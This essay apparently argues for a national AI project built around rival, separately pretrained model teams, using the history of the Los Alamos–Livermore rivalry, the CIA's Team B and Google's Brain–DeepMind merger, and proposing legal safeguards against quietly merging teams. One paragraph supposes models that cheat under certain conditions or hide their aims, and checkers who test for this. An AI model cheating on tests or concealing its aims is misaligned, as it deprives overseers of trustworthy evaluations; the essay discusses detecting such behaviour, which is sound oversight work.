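The United States has kept two rival teams of nuclear weapons designers for more than seventy years. The physicist Edward Teller campaigned for a second laboratory because he thought Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed a second laboratory, but the Air Force was ready to support one. The commission opened it at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Two months later Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device, so Teller's complaint lost much of its force.

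Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, largely failed. In 1956 its designers promised the Navy a warhead small enough for a submarine missile, and the missile entered service with that warhead in 1960. But rivalry did not prevent every mistake. In the 1960s the government found that a safety device in many of these warheads could jam and keep them from exploding, and had to repair them.

The laboratories also reviewed each other's designs, which became more important after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Each year the laboratory directors report on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, a duty that Congress put into law in 2002. The law also requires the laboratories to use "red teams", groups of experts who challenge the assessments. A plural AI project would need a similar system of review. The laboratories' experience shows that reviewers can work for decades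 on a product that nobody is allowed to test fully.

The CIA's experience was worse. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts write rival estimates of Soviet strategic forces from the same secret evidence that his analysts used. The best-known panel, later called Team B, was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and predicted about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had about 235 that year.

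The critics had some reason to demand a second opinion, since the CIA had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. But the organisers chose panel members known for their dark view of Soviet intentions, so the exercise replaced one possible bias with another. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its own estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that they, like the panel's, had overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernise.

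The two cases seem to differ in the kind of evidence that could settle an argument. Livermore's first devices visibly failed, whereas no experiment could reveal what Soviet leaders intended. Claims about AI models can be of either kind. If checkers show that a model cheats under certain conditions, the builders can run the same test. A claim that a model has hidden aims, with no behaviour to point to, is much more like Team B's estimate. A project should therefore require its checkers, wherever possible, to back their claims with repeatable tests.

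### What would stop a director from merging the teams?

Google once had some internal pluralism. Google Brain, which began in 2011, and DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, published competing work on language models. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers reported that developers were building models that were too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed much larger ones. Days later, another Google team presented PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on about half as much text as Chinchilla. PaLM 2 was smaller than PaLM and was trained on more text.

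On April 20, 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. The new group concentrated on one family of models, Gemini. DeepMind had spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but Google ended those talks in 2021. The merger may well have been good business, since Google remains one of the three leaders. It also shows that a parent company can end internal rivalry simply by deciding to, and that it is most likely to do so when an outside competitor pulls ahead.

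Forethought's doubts about legal limits on a national project also apply to the project's internal teams. Unlike separate companies, these teams have no owners, customers or right to sue of their own unless a law provides a substitute.

Some rival units inside governments have survived because something outside their own organisation protected them. The Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory benefited first from the Air Force's interest and later from the end of nuclear testing. In 1995 an advisory group proposed moving Livermore's weapons design work to Los Alamos, but that September President Clinton decided to keep both laboratories because the country would need their judgement if it could no longer test weapons.

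Congress has protected a unit more directly by setting its minimum size. After the Second World War, Army leaders tried to reduce the Marine Corps to a small force. In 1952 Congress required the Corps to have at least three combat divisions and three air wings, a rule that still applies. The director of the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme is instead protected by an eight-year term, which makes the post less dependent on any one president.

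A law for an AI project with competing teams could combine these protections. It could require at least two separately pretrained model lineages and guarantee the smaller team 20% of the chips. The heads of the teams could serve fixed terms and report disagreements directly to Congress. The director might also have to give Congress 90 days' notice before merging the teams, so that it could object. An auditor could compare the models' weights to check that no team had quietly adopted another's base model.

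That last check matters because the teams might merge without a formal order. If one team fell behind, its engineers could ask to fine-tune the stronger model, or the director could borrow their chips for an urgent run and never return them. The project would then have only one model lineage, even though its organisation chart would still show two teams.

Congress can also repeal its protections or stop funding them, as it did with the F-35's second engine. Secrecy would make this easier, because few people outside the project would know that the teams had merged. The danger would be greatest in a race with China, when pooling the chips in one team would seem most urgent.

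Using separate contractors would also make the teams harder to merge, because a director cannot merge companies as easily as departments. The nuclear laboratories had less of this protection because the University of California managed both from 1952 until 2006. A project that hired different companies to run its teams could do better, provided the contracts guaranteed each company its own staff, its own model and enough chips to train the next one.
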